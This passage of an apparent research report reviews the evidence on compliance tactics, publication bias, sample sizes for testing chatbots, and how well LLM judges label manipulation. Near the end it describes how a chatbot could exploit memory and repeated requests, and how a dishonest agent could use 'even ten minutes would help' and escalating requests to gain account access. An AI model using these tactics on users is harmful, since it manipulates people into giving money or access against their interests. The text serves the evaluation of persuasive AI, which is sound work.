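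The students in Strenta and DeJong's study believed that a test had revealed something about them. A parent who says "someone as mature as you will want to study" offers no such evidence, and the child can see that the compliment is meant to persuade. The case of a chatbot that tells a user "you're clearly a generous person" after a long conversation is somewhere between these two.

### How the single-message tactics compare

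"Even a penny will help" is the best supported of these tactics for increasing the number of people who say yes, because several meta-analyses agree that it does so and the average effect is close to the one originally reported. "But you are free to refuse" has a similar average effect and has been tested on many more people, but in fewer trustworthy studies. In the table, a dash means that the evidence described here comes from individual experiments, not a pooled estimate.

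| Tactic | Pooled effect | Replication record |
|---|---|---|
| "Even a penny will help" | r = .22 for saying yes and −.23 for the amount given; .18 for saying yes without postal requests and pledges | Later averages match the founding experiment; results by post are mixed; meta-analyses disagree about totals |
| Favour first (pre-giving) | – | Later experiments also found an effect; it fades with time and disappears for antisocial requests |
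| "But you are free to refuse" | g = 0.44 (r of about .21) | About half the founding effect; only seven studies with a low risk of bias; weaker when not face to face |
| Disrupt-then-reframe | Positive on average | Works only when both parts are present |
| That's-not-all | – | Worked for cheap goods but failed for an expensive one |
| Empty reason | – | Founding result came from very small groups; a partial replication found that the reason matters |
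| Pique | r = .27 | 17 comparisons; works better in France and for small amounts |
| Guilt | .26 | 47 effects; applies to guilt people feel, not to every appeal to guilt |
| Labelling someone as kind | – | Strenta and DeJong's experiment supports it, but only with a label that people had reason to believe |

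## Publication bias and the size of test that AI evaluators would need

Ferguson and colleagues pooled foot-in-the-door experiments with prosocial requests, and half of those experiments had 74 participants or fewer, about 37 per group. Experiments this small can detect only large effects. If journals mostly publish the ones that find an effect, the pooled averages for these tactics are too high, and an evaluator who uses them to plan a chatbot test will recruit too few people.

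### How a 10-point effect can look like 26

Suppose a tactic raises compliance from 30% to 40%, and researchers test it with 40 people in each group. About 35% of all participants comply. The gap between the two groups varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 0.107, or 10.7 percentage points. To be statistically significant, a gap has to be at least about 1.96 standard errors, or 21 points. The true gap is 10 points, so the result can be significant only if the experiment overestimates it.

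If researchers ran 100 such experiments, about 15 would be significant, with an average gap of 26 points. The other 85 would have an average gap of 7 points. The effect readers see then depends on which experiments journals publish.

| What journals publish | Average published effect (true effect: 10 points) |
|---|---|
| All 100 experiments | 10 points |
| The 15 significant ones and a fifth of the rest | 16 points |
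| Only the 15 significant ones | 26 points |

Even if a tactic had no effect, about one experiment in 40 would show a significant increase, and that increase would again be at least 21 points.

Flexible analysis makes such false successes more common. A researcher could count the people who said yes, the people who turned up, the amount they gave, or any of these after leaving out participants who seemed suspicious. If a tactic does nothing and the researcher tests five independent measures, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Measures from the same experiment usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

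### What audits have found

The largest audit of this kind of research covers charitable giving. *What works to increase charitable donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 reviews of 1,339 studies, including reviews of door-in-the-face, "even a penny will help" and the pique technique. Only 10 of the 21 reviews tested for publication bias (Supplementary File 1). Neither Bolkan and Rains's review of "even a penny" nor the one by Lee and colleagues did. Only one review clearly described having two people assess the quality of each study, and it looked at blinding but no other major source of bias.

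Saeri and colleagues then graded how much confidence the evidence for each technique deserves. Pique got a "low" grade, which means the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate. Every other technique got "very low", which means the true effect is probably markedly different. Even pique's grade is limited, because all the requests for money were for less than $3.

The audit found less evidence that requesters who know the hypothesis influence the result. In research on whether seeing others give makes people more generous, the 21 blinded studies found effects similar to those in the other 67. This is somewhat reassuring, but those studies did not test a requester's wording.

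Mistakes in the statistics also tend to favour the researchers' hypotheses. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper in which René Bekkers and colleagues ran automatic checks on papers about giving. They found at least one statistical error in 46% of the papers they could check. In 13%, an error changed whether a result was significant, and 70% of those errors helped the study's own hypothesis, compared with the roughly half expected if errors were random.

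Some studies may be too unreliable to use. Nicolas Guéguen contributed to the evidence on "but you are free to refuse", "even a penny" and low-ball. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports that a journal retracted five of his papers, including two on touch and compliance, for reasons including implausible methods and data. His university had cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. Nick Brown, one of the researchers who raised the problems, thinks they affect dozens of Guéguen's papers.

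An earlier investigation covered six other papers, including one on foot-in-the-door by email or website and one on "you are free to", and found errors in all six. The journal's editors, Darnon and Klein (2019), issued expressions of concern about five but decided they could not establish misconduct with enough certainty. Before using an average for any of these tactics, an evaluator should recalculate it without Guéguen's papers.

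### How much the effects shrink

*The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* provides the best check on a single tactic, telling people "but you are free to refuse". The seven studies with a low risk of bias had an average effect of g = 0.11 (95% CI −0.18 to 0.40), a quarter of the overall average of 0.44. An effect of 0.11 would raise compliance from 30% to about 35%. The interval includes both no effect and one nearly as large as the overall average. The researchers also estimated that only 6% of all the experiments ever run on the tactic, published or not, would have been significant, when chance alone would produce 5%. One of the researchers, Alexandre Pascual, had helped to introduce the tactic, so he had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

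Foot-in-the-door did better, though the check was weaker. Ferguson and colleagues used two statistical methods to look for missing studies. One tests whether small experiments show larger effects than large ones, which would suggest that unsuccessful small experiments are missing. It found no sign of bias. The other estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published. It suggested bias, but its corrected effect was slightly larger than the original (0.47 instead of 0.44). They found no unpublished experiments and concluded that 0.44 may still be too high.

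The same two methods reduced the estimated average effect of moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a lapse, from 0.25 to roughly zero. A large replication across many laboratories had already found an effect of d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original study.

Multi-laboratory replications give a better estimate of typical shrinkage, because the teams register their plans in advance and report the results whatever they are. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, summarise a comparison by Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson of 15 psychological topics that had both a meta-analysis and a replication of this kind. The effects in the meta-analyses were on average nearly three times as large as those in the replications, and the usual corrections for publication bias did not remove the difference. *Investigating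 the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found similar shrinkage in single studies. Its replications of 164 papers had a median effect of r = .10, compared with .25 in the originals, and about half succeeded.

Other estimates of the bias are smaller. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022), a survey of over 68,000 meta-analyses in four fields, estimates it at d = 0.13 in psychology. If 30% of people would comply without foot-in-the-door, subtracting 0.13 from the tactic's average effect would put compliance with it at about 45%, while dividing the average by three would put it at about 37%. Without a large replication of the tactic, an evaluator should plan for the smaller effect.

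Publication bias may not be the only reason for the gap. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 13 of the 15 meta-analyses using only the results that were not significant in the expected direction. This correction is deliberately harsh. In the example of 100 experiments, it would give 7 points when the true effect is 10. The corrected effect was still larger than the replication's in 62% of the meta-analyses.

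Lewis and colleagues suggest that researchers who study an effect for years adapt their materials to local participants, whereas a multi-laboratory project gives all participants the same materials. One original study asked non-Muslim British students to imagine meeting a Muslim. The replication's 35 sites spanned nine countries, where prejudice against Muslims probably varied, but 34 of the sites kept Muslims as the outgroup. A chatbot test could go wrong in the same way if its small request suited people in one country and puzzled people in another, so evaluators should try out the wording first.

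### A test with a chatbot

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether foot-in-the-door works for a chatbot. The target request is to fill in an unpaid 15-minute questionnaire for a food bank the next day. The evaluator randomly assigns people to three groups:

- **Direct request:** a chatbot asks them to fill in the questionnaire.
- **Small request first:** another chatbot asks them three quick questions about food waste, and then the first chatbot makes the target request.
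- **Unrelated exchange first:** the other chatbot talks to them for equally long about packing a suitcase, and then the first chatbot makes the target request.

The third group shows whether any friendly conversation would have worked as well. In earlier research, compliance fell when the same person made both requests with no delay, and using two chatbots avoids that combination. The chatbot that makes the target request should use fixed wording and have no access to the earlier conversation. Otherwise it might word the request more warmly for people who had just helped, as a human requester might.

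The number of people needed depends on the two compliance rates, p₁ and p₂:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To compare rates of 30% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350.

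| True rise in compliance | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% (published average for foot-in-the-door) | 90 | 270 |
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 1,060 |
| 30% to 37% (a third of the published effect) | 710 | 2,130 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 4,120 |

An evaluator who trusted the published average would recruit 90 people per group. If the true rise were only seven points, that test would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. Li and colleagues therefore advise researchers to correct for publication bias by default when they use a meta-analysis to predict the result of a replication.

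Even 350 people per group may be too few, because the tactic has to beat both the direct request and the unrelated exchange. Giving each comparison 90% power makes the chance of passing both at least 80%, but requires about 470 people per group. Some people will refuse the small request, and the evaluator has to count them too, as Freedman and Fraser did. If a third refuse and the tactic has no effect on them, a 10-point effect on everyone else shrinks to under seven points overall, and the test needs about 780 people per group. Choosing a small request that almost everyone will grant reduces the number of people needed.

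The evaluator should record who completes the questionnaire as well as who agrees to complete it, because some tactics, such as door-in-the-face, can raise agreement more than action. Ferguson and colleagues counted a promise to volunteer as real behaviour if participants believed the request was genuine, so their average does not show how many people followed through. Measuring completion requires a larger sample. If two thirds of those who agree finish the questionnaire, agreement rates of 30% and 40% become completion rates of 20% and 27%, and the test needs about 630 people per group for a single comparison.

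Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should publish a plan that fixes:

- the model version and the exact wording of both requests
- the main outcome, such as finishing the questionnaire within 48 hours
- the comparisons between groups
- the number of participants, so that nobody stops as soon as the result looks good
- how to count people who drop out or answer "maybe later"

A plan does not guarantee that the result will be published. An AI company may prefer to publish tests in which its model failed to influence people, which would bias the record in the opposite direction from the bias in psychology journals. One remedy is for journals to accept studies before the data are collected. The European Association of Social Psychology's *Call for papers special journal issue* (2026) announces this format at *Social Influence*, which will publish accepted studies regardless of their results.

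This test would still use a request for a good cause, like most of the older experiments. To find out whether the tactic works equally well for selling insurance, an evaluator would need a direct-request group and a tactic group for each kind of request. Detecting a 10-point difference between the tactic's effects on the two requests would take about 700 people in each of the four groups. That is a large sample by the standards of compliance research, but Google DeepMind's manipulation study had 10,101 participants. If all the participants came from one country, the test also wouldn't show whether the tactic works equally well elsewhere, and correcting for publication bias can't make up for untested requests or countries.

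### Whether inflated effects still rank the tactics

An evaluator who accepts that the published effects are too large might still use them to decide which tactics matter most. If every average were three times too high, the tactics would still rank in the same order. Lewis and colleagues provide some support for this use. Across the 15 topics, those with larger published averages usually had larger effects in the replications too (correlation .72, 95% CI .32 to .90).

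That correlation is less helpful for compliance tactics because their published averages are close together. Foot-in-the-door, low-ball and "but you are free to refuse" have an r of about .21, and "even a penny" has .22. Small differences in bias could put these four in any order. Bias also depends on the size of the experiments. Suppose two tactics each raise compliance from 30% to 40%, and journals publish only statistically significant results. If researchers tested one with 40 people per group and the other with 400, the first would appear to add 26 percentage points and the second 11.

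A tactic's rank can change considerably when only low-risk studies are counted. The average effect of "but you are free to refuse" in those studies is equivalent to an r of about .05, which would drop it from level with foot-in-the-door to well below door-in-the-face (.14 for verbal compliance). The interval is too wide to be sure of its new rank, but its earlier rank no longer has good support.

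Rankings of fundraising methods have also changed. Commons Library lists four methods that increased donations in the 2022 review by Saeri and colleagues: emphasising individual beneficiaries, making donations visible, describing their impact and offering tax deductions. Lake reports that in the replications Bekkers and colleagues examined, describing impact and offering tax incentives still increased donations, although the tax effect was smaller than earlier studies had claimed. Naming a single beneficiary showed no advantage in field experiments, and publicly recognising donors did not reliably increase giving.

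A direct test of the tactics' ranking would need about 4,100 people per group to distinguish a tactic that gets 40% of people to comply from one that gets 37%. Until someone runs such a test, evaluators could use the published effects to choose which tactics to try first. They should not use those effects to weight a model's score, for example by counting each use of pique (.27) as twice as serious as each use of door-in-the-face.

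## Whether the tactics work when a machine makes the request

Almost every effect size for these tactics comes from experiments in which one person asked another for something. A chatbot can use the same words, but people may not feel guilty about refusing one or care what it thinks of them. Whether a tactic works when a chatbot uses it depends partly on what the tactic requires people to believe about the requester.

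### What each tactic needs from the requester

Foot-in-the-door should carry over easily to requests from machines if Freedman and Fraser's explanation is right. People who answer a few questions about food waste can conclude that they are helpful no matter who asks the questions, because the conclusion is about themselves. Under Cialdini's explanation, that people wish to be consistent, the requester also doesn't matter if people want to see themselves as consistent. If they mainly want to look consistent to others, the tactic requires an observer whose opinion matters to them.

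Door-in-the-face depends more on the requester. A smaller request is a concession only if the requester gives something up, and a chatbot that asks for £500, is refused, and then asks for £20 loses nothing. People might still see a concession by the charity that runs the chatbot, since it could have used the £500. If the tactic works through guilt or social responsibility instead, its effect depends on who would benefit, and hungry children benefit as much from a donation requested by a chatbot as from one requested by a person.

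"Even a penny will help" should work for a chatbot if the phrase works by taking away the excuse that someone can't afford to give. If it works because refusing a penny looks mean, it will work for a chatbot only if people mind looking mean to one, or suspect that someone at the charity will read the conversation. The low-ball tactic doesn't depend on who makes the request if people feel committed to the action they agreed to. If they feel committed to the person who asked, the tactic will work for a machine only if people can feel committed to a machine.

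Pre-giving seems to need a favour that took the giver some effort. Regan's assistant had to fetch the Coca-Cola. A chatbot can write someone a birthday poem in a second and do the same for a million other people, so the user may feel they owe it nothing.

### Returning favours to computers and robots

Experiments suggest that people do return favours to machines. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes an experiment in which 76 people did two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. It gave half the participants very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. In the second, participants could help a computer match its colours to human perception by doing as many on-screen colour comparisons as they chose. Half the participants did the second task on the same computer as before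 and half on an identical one.

Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed at the same computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average, and those who moved to the other one completed 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. A good mood after useful help can't explain the gap, because both groups had received the same help. Among people who had received mediocre results, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved.

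The size of the effect is uncertain. The published t statistic for the number of comparisons (14.60) implies that the two groups differed by nearly five standard deviations, which is not believable for 38 people comparing colours.

People have also agreed to a robot's request more often after it helped them. In one experiment, people played a trivia game with a robot teammate that gave them either right or wrong answers. The robot then asked them to spend 15 minutes on a pattern-recognition task. Of those given right answers, 60% agreed, compared with 33% of those given wrong ones. People's ratings of the robot's warmth, competence and trustworthiness did not predict who agreed, so liking is unlikely to explain the result. But some of the 27-point gap may come from people punishing the unhelpful robot rather than rewarding the helpful one.

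In both experiments the help was part of a task, so it was not quite an unrequested favour. *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor* (Moberg, Downs and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Regan's original study. A humanoid robot called Pepper asked 72 people to buy raffle tickets, and people were more likely to respond if Pepper had first done them a favour.

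The favours in these experiments required no sacrifice from the machines, so sacrifice may matter less than the theory implies. Pre-giving could therefore work for a chatbot, even though it gives up almost nothing to do a favour.

### Foot-in-the-door from avatars, robots and chatbots

Psychologists first extended foot-in-the-door to virtual worlds, where players meet as animated figures called avatars. In 2009 Paul Eastwick and Wendi Gardner approached players in a world called There.com and asked some of them if they could take a screenshot. They then asked the players to teleport to a virtual Rio for another picture. Players who had allowed the first screenshot were more likely to go to Rio than those who heard only the second request.

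*To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World* (2020) describes a similar experiment in Second Life, in which the requester's avatar looked like a man, a woman, a flower, a balloon or a cube. The tactic appeared to double compliance for the human-like avatars and make no difference for the objects. But 87 of the 287 players who heard the small request refused it, and the researchers left them out of the results, whereas Freedman and Fraser counted such people. The last column of the table shows roughly what the results would be if all 87 had also refused to go to Rio, assuming that the same share of players refused each kind of avatar.

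| Requester's avatar | Rio request only | After the small request, without refusers | After the small request, with refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Flower, balloon or cube | 36% | 39% | 27% |

On this harsher count, the human-like avatars still gain about 17 points, while the objects lose about nine. The experiment suggests that a requester's appearance matters, but it can't show whether being a machine matters, because a person controlled every avatar and Second Life players would expect that.

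Robots provide a more direct test. In an experiment, Seungcheol Lee and Yuhua Liang (2019) found a strong foot-in-the-door effect when a robot made both requests. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023) report in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* that the robot's credibility and performance made no difference to the effect. One would expect this if people are drawing conclusions about themselves.

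Paying for the first favour may spoil the tactic for robots, as it did for Zuckerman's telephone callers. In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016) had a robot play rock-paper-scissors with people. According to Büttner and colleagues, the robot asked people for a small favour during the game, offering some of them extra money in return, and later asked for help with another task. People who had been offered money helped less. They may have disliked the bribe or thought the robot was malfunctioning.

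The tactic also worked for a chatbot in an online experiment. German participants asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. The chatbot asked some of them to rate the conversation from one to five stars, then immediately asked whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. It asked the others only about the questionnaire. The odds of agreeing to fill it in were 2.5 times as high among those first asked for a rating, even though the same requester made both requests with no delay, the combination that backfired in Chartrand and colleagues' study.

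For half of the participants, the chatbot also called itself Alex, said "I", made small talk and responded to how they said they were feeling. These changes raised the odds of agreement about fourfold. But the tactic was not significantly stronger among people who felt more as if they were dealing with another person. This conflicts with the Second Life result, although the analysis covered only 153 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

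This analysis also left out 22 people who refused to give a star rating, probably about a quarter of those the chatbot asked. If half of the control group agreed to the questionnaire, an odds ratio of 2.5 would mean that 71% agreed after giving a rating. If everyone who refused to give a rating would also have refused the questionnaire, agreement among everyone asked for a rating would be about 54%. The true figure is probably between 54% and 71%, so the experiment is weak evidence that the tactic worked.

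### Door-in-the-face from a robot

Büttner and colleagues tested door-in-the-face with a talking robot in a shopping street in Goslar, Germany. The robot asked passers-by to spend two hours a week for two years introducing international students to German culture. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. A control group received only the second request. The robot followed a script and used no AI.

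Of the 53 people who heard the large request first, 13 agreed to it and another 9 agreed to the single event. Altogether, 41.5% agreed to one of the two requests, compared with 51.0% of the 49 people in the control group. The difference was not significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 10. At this level of compliance, human requesters would get an average rise of about 14 points, so the robot probably did worse than that average.

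This result doesn't show that people ignore a robot's concessions, because door-in-the-face needs a first request that people refuse, and a quarter of the participants agreed to volunteer for two years. In the replication of Cialdini's experiment in Cologne, under 5% agreed to the equivalent request. The tactic also tends to work less well when many people would agree to the smaller request anyway, as half of the control group did.

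Some participants explained afterwards that they had answered "yes" or "no" arbitrarily to test the robot's speech recognition. They expected no consequences and felt no obligation to keep a promise to a robot. Agreeing to a machine's request may therefore be even weaker evidence of what people will do than agreeing to a person's.

A machine that gives way may also lose credibility. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) found in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* that people lost confidence in a robot's competence when it followed their advice, but were unwilling to reveal this to the robot. That reluctance suggests that people can care how they come across to a machine. Tactics that rely on people not wanting to look mean or inconsistent may work only when people do care about this.

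### Do people still treat computers as social actors?

Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed a general explanation for results like these, known as "computers are social actors". They argued that human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, so when a computer praises people or takes turns in a conversation, they respond by habit as they would to a person, even though they know it has no feelings. Nass and Byron Reeves claimed that this happens to everyone and that experience with computers doesn't prevent it. If so, tactics that work for human requesters should mostly work for chatbots too, and should keep working as people gain experience with them.

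Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of the experiments behind this theory. A computer taught people 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and praised its own teaching. They then rated its performance, either on that computer or on an identical one next door. People tend to give kinder feedback on someone's work when that person asks for it, so kinder ratings on the first computer would suggest that people were being polite to it.

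In the original 1994 experiment, which had about ten people per group, ratings averaged 5.6 when people gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they gave them on a different one. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both cases. She suggests that people treat technology socially only while it is new. In the early 1990s, people who used computers every day mostly used them to write documents and emails, so a computer that talked about its own performance would have been strange to them.

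The replication is good evidence against the claim that the response is universal and permanent, but weaker evidence about compliance, because it measured politeness and nobody asked participants for a favour. The computer also avoided the word "I", as in the original, whereas most chatbots use it routinely. Heyselaar adds that people today may assume all computers are connected, in which case they might have been polite to both computers.

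Heyselaar's novelty explanation doesn't fit every earlier result well. She cites a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as familiar technologies that people did not treat socially, but few people had much experience of either at the time. The number of social cues a machine gives may matter as much as its novelty. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* describes the theory as applying to technology with cues that people recognise as social. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* takes her result seriously but still predicts that people will treat language models socially, because the models are new and give richer cues than a desktop computer.

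People may also be learning a separate set of habits for machines, an idea that *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* discusses. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might thank it out of habit but refuse its requests without hesitation. If so, neither the experiments with human requesters nor those with 1990s computers would predict responses to a chatbot very well.

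Evaluators could test the novelty explanation by repeating Fogg and Nass's experiment with chatbots, recruiting both daily users and people who rarely use them. If the explanation is right, daily users should distinguish less between the chatbot that helped them and another one. Evaluators would have to make clear that the second chatbot was a different system, since many users might assume that two chat windows lead to the same model.

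### Tests with language models

In more recent experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, language models got people to sign petitions and give to charity. This leaves little doubt that people will act on a model's requests, but the experiments did not isolate any single tactic.

In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o lists of strategies for requesting charitable donations. The model tried to persuade 300 simulated donors, also played by GPT-4o.

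| Strategies available to the model | Simulated donors persuaded |
|---|---|
| No list | 55% |
| 10 strategies, including foot-in-the-door | 76% |
| 31 strategies, including door-in-the-face and reciprocity, with descriptions | 83% |

The longer list helped, but it added about 20 strategies at once, so we can't tell whether door-in-the-face or reciprocity contributed to the gain. Simulated donors also have no money or reputation to lose, and a model trained on text about door-in-the-face may just imitate a person who falls for it.

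A cleaner experiment would keep the wording of each request the same and vary who participants think is writing. Half would believe they were talking to a charity worker and half to a chatbot. Within each half, some would get a small request before the target request, and others would get only the target request. If the small request increased compliance more for the charity worker than for the chatbot, the tactic's effect would depend partly on who seems to be asking. The researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

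### A requester that never tires or forgets

A door-to-door charity worker may be too embarrassed to ask a third time and may forget what each person promised last spring. A chatbot has neither limitation, which could matter more than whether each tactic works slightly better or worse when a machine uses it.

How much a chatbot gains by repeating a request depends on how many of the people who refuse are open to changing their minds. Suppose that 5% of people agree the first time it asks. If everyone had a 5% chance of agreeing each time, 40% would have agreed after ten requests. Now suppose that a quarter of people are undecided and have a 20% chance of agreeing each time, while the rest will never agree. The first request would still persuade 5% of people, but only about 22% would have agreed after ten. Repetition would mainly wear down the undecided, and it might also annoy people enough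 that they leave.

A machine doesn't necessarily become more influential as people spend more time with it. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. In another study, people did not form a stronger relationship with a robot that encouraged healthy habits over repeated sessions, although those who felt more attached to it responded more actively to some of its strategies.

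Memory would let a chatbot meet conditions that human requesters often miss. It could wait a few days after a yes, ask again at once after a no and ask soon after a favour, and do this for every user. It could also remind someone in June that in March they said they cared a lot about animals. No experiment on human requesters shows how well such a reminder works after three months, but people need to remember an earlier agreement to want to be consistent with it.

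The company behind a chatbot can also choose whether two requests seem to come from the same requester. It could have one model use a different name for each request in foot-in-the-door, and the same name for both in door-in-the-face or low-ball. An evaluator therefore needs to record who the user thought was making each request, as well as which model wrote the messages.

Small effects matter more when a tactic reaches many people. Raising compliance by one percentage point gets a collector who knocks on 100 doors about one more yes, but it gets a company with ten million users 100,000 more. A company with that many users could also detect effects too small for any psychology laboratory to find. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% takes about 315,000 people per group, which might be a single day's traffic. The company could then keep whichever wording worked best.

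### When the small contribution is access

None of these experiments with machines tested "even a penny will help". If the phrase works best when someone is there to see the refusal, it may work less well in a chat window.

If the phrase persuades someone to donate a small amount, they lose only that amount. But an AI agent may ask for access instead of money, for example by saying that even ten minutes in someone's email account would help it finish a task. Ten minutes is long enough to reset the passwords of accounts linked to that address, even though it sounds as trivial as a penny. The damage depends on what the agent can do before the permission ends, and the agent can keep any files it copied afterwards.

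The phrase could also suit a dishonest agent better than a charity. A charity may raise no more money if more people donate but each gives less. An agent that needs only one way into a company's network loses nothing if each employee grants it less access, as long as more of them grant some.

An agent might also escalate its requests for access, asking first to read a calendar, then to send invitations, and then to send any email. Requests for personal information can escalate in a similar way, and *From web forms to chatbots* by Adam and Benlian reports that websites are already replacing forms with chatbots to get visitors to disclose more. An experiment on access could use a dummy email account to compare the permissions people grant after "even ten minutes would help" with those they grant after a plain request.

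### Which tactics carry over

In the table, "supported" means a machine using the tactic has raised compliance in at least one experiment. "Plausible" means the tactic could work for a machine, but the direct evidence is weak or negative. "Untested" means none of the experiments with machines described above used the tactic.

| Tactic | What it needs from the requester | Does a machine supply it? | Tests with machines | Verdict |
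|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Nothing, if it works through self-image; an onlooker, if people want to look consistent | Yes for self-image; partly as an onlooker | Strong effect for a robot; positive result for a banking chatbot, but without those who refused the small request | Supported for robots, plausible for chatbots |
| Door-in-the-face | Giving something up, or a cause people feel guilty about refusing | Perhaps, on behalf of a charity | No significant effect for a robot, but many people accepted the large request | Plausible |
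| Low-ball | Nothing, if people feel committed to the action; otherwise a requester they feel committed to | Yes for the action; unclear for the requester | – | Untested |
| Favour first (pre-giving) | A favour, perhaps a costly one | Yes, though at almost no cost | People gave more help to computers and robots that had helped them | Supported |
| "Even a penny will help" | Nothing, if it removes excuses; an onlooker, if refusing looks mean | Yes for excuses; partly as an onlooker | – | Untested, for both money and access |
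| "But you are free to refuse" | A believable promise not to press | Yes, if it stops asking after a refusal | – | Untested |

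## Whether tactics can be labelled reliably and whether the labels predict influence

Even if foot-in-the-door works for a chatbot, an evaluator who wants to count its use has to recognise it in thousands of conversations, usually with an LLM judge. The count is evidence of influence only if people change more in conversations where the chatbot uses the tactic. Researchers have tested both the labelling and its link to influence, and the results are discouraging for measuring influence from transcripts.

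### A test with 58 techniques

The Social Influence Technique Taxonomy (SITT) includes tactics that Muir and colleagues' list leaves out, such as foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and low-ball. In *Unraveling SITT* (2025), Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues took most of the taxonomy's 58 techniques from a review of experiments by Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb. Nine judges sorted the techniques into nine categories, such as appeals to emotion, reciprocity and consistency.

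To test whether language models could spot the techniques, the team compiled 746 short dialogues. They took 488 from a collection of film dialogues that contain manipulation and 99 from a set of persuasive conversations, and had GPT-4o write the other 159. A language model translated the borrowed dialogues into Polish with instructions to make any manipulation more prominent, which should have made the techniques easier to spot than in ordinary conversation.

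Eleven annotators with expertise in social influence, aged 23 on average, labelled the Polish versions. Each looked for techniques from only about two of the nine categories. Three specialists then checked at least a tenth of each annotator's work. They accepted 87% of the labels on average, but only 73% of those from the least accurate annotator.

The researchers asked five language models to label the same dialogues and scored them with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the annotators' labels. Recall is the share of the annotators' labels that the model finds. F1 is low if either of them is low:

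F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a precision of .65 and a recall of .34 when it labelled categories:

F1 = 2 × 0.65 × 0.34 / (0.65 + 0.34) ≈ 0.45

About two thirds of the categories this model identified were correct, but it missed two thirds of those the annotators had marked. Its F1 fell to .31 on individual techniques. The best score for categories in English translation was .40. PLLuM, a model made specifically for Polish, scored lowest, at .14.

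The results for tactics that psychologists have tested in experiments were mostly poor.

| Technique | Dialogues that contain it | Found by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | 5 | 2 |
| Door-in-the-face | 7 | 1 |
| Low-ball | 5 | 0 |
| "Even a penny will help" | 9 | 0 |
| That's-not-all | 49 | 0 |
| Favour first (pre-giving) | 17 | 8 |
| Pique | 85 | 7 |
| Empty reason | 77 | 1 |
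| Guilt | 234 | About 66 |

The task design probably explains the zero for "even a penny will help", which is surprising given how distinctive the wording is. The models first picked categories for a dialogue and then chose techniques only from those categories. The taxonomy puts "even a penny" under consistency, along with foot-in-the-door, low-ball and that's-not-all. Claude identified that category in only 8% of the dialogues that had it, so it could seldom choose "even a penny".

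Psychologists mostly think "even a penny" works because it removes an excuse for refusing or makes people afraid of looking mean, so a model could reasonably fail to connect it with consistency. Following Dolinski's advice to describe tactics separately from the theories about them would help. A judge that looked for the phrase itself would probably find the tactic far more often.

Uneven recall also distorts comparisons between chatbots. Claude found 47% of the dialogues with appeals to emotion and 8% of those with appeals to consistency. Suppose one chatbot appeals to emotion in 100 conversations and another appeals to consistency in 100. Claude would flag about 47 of the first chatbot's conversations and 8 of the second's, so the second would look much safer.

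The taxonomy defines the pique technique as any unusual wording that arouses interest, and the annotators found it in more than a tenth of the dialogues. Studies measured the effect of pique using odd requests for small change, so their results wouldn't apply to most of these dialogues.

Some of the errors counted against the models may be the annotators' errors. GPT-4o first predicted the categories in each dialogue, and the researchers used its predictions to decide which annotators would see that dialogue. If a model named a technique that none of those annotators were looking for, it lost marks even if it was right. The annotators also did not meet beforehand to agree on how to treat doubtful cases.

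### Whether a better judge would help

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so a current model would probably score above .45. But a more recent test, from Google DeepMind's manipulation study, suggests that better models will solve only part of the problem.

Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples of the eight manipulative cues, which outside experts had labelled. It agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a second set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged and which included no obvious negatives.

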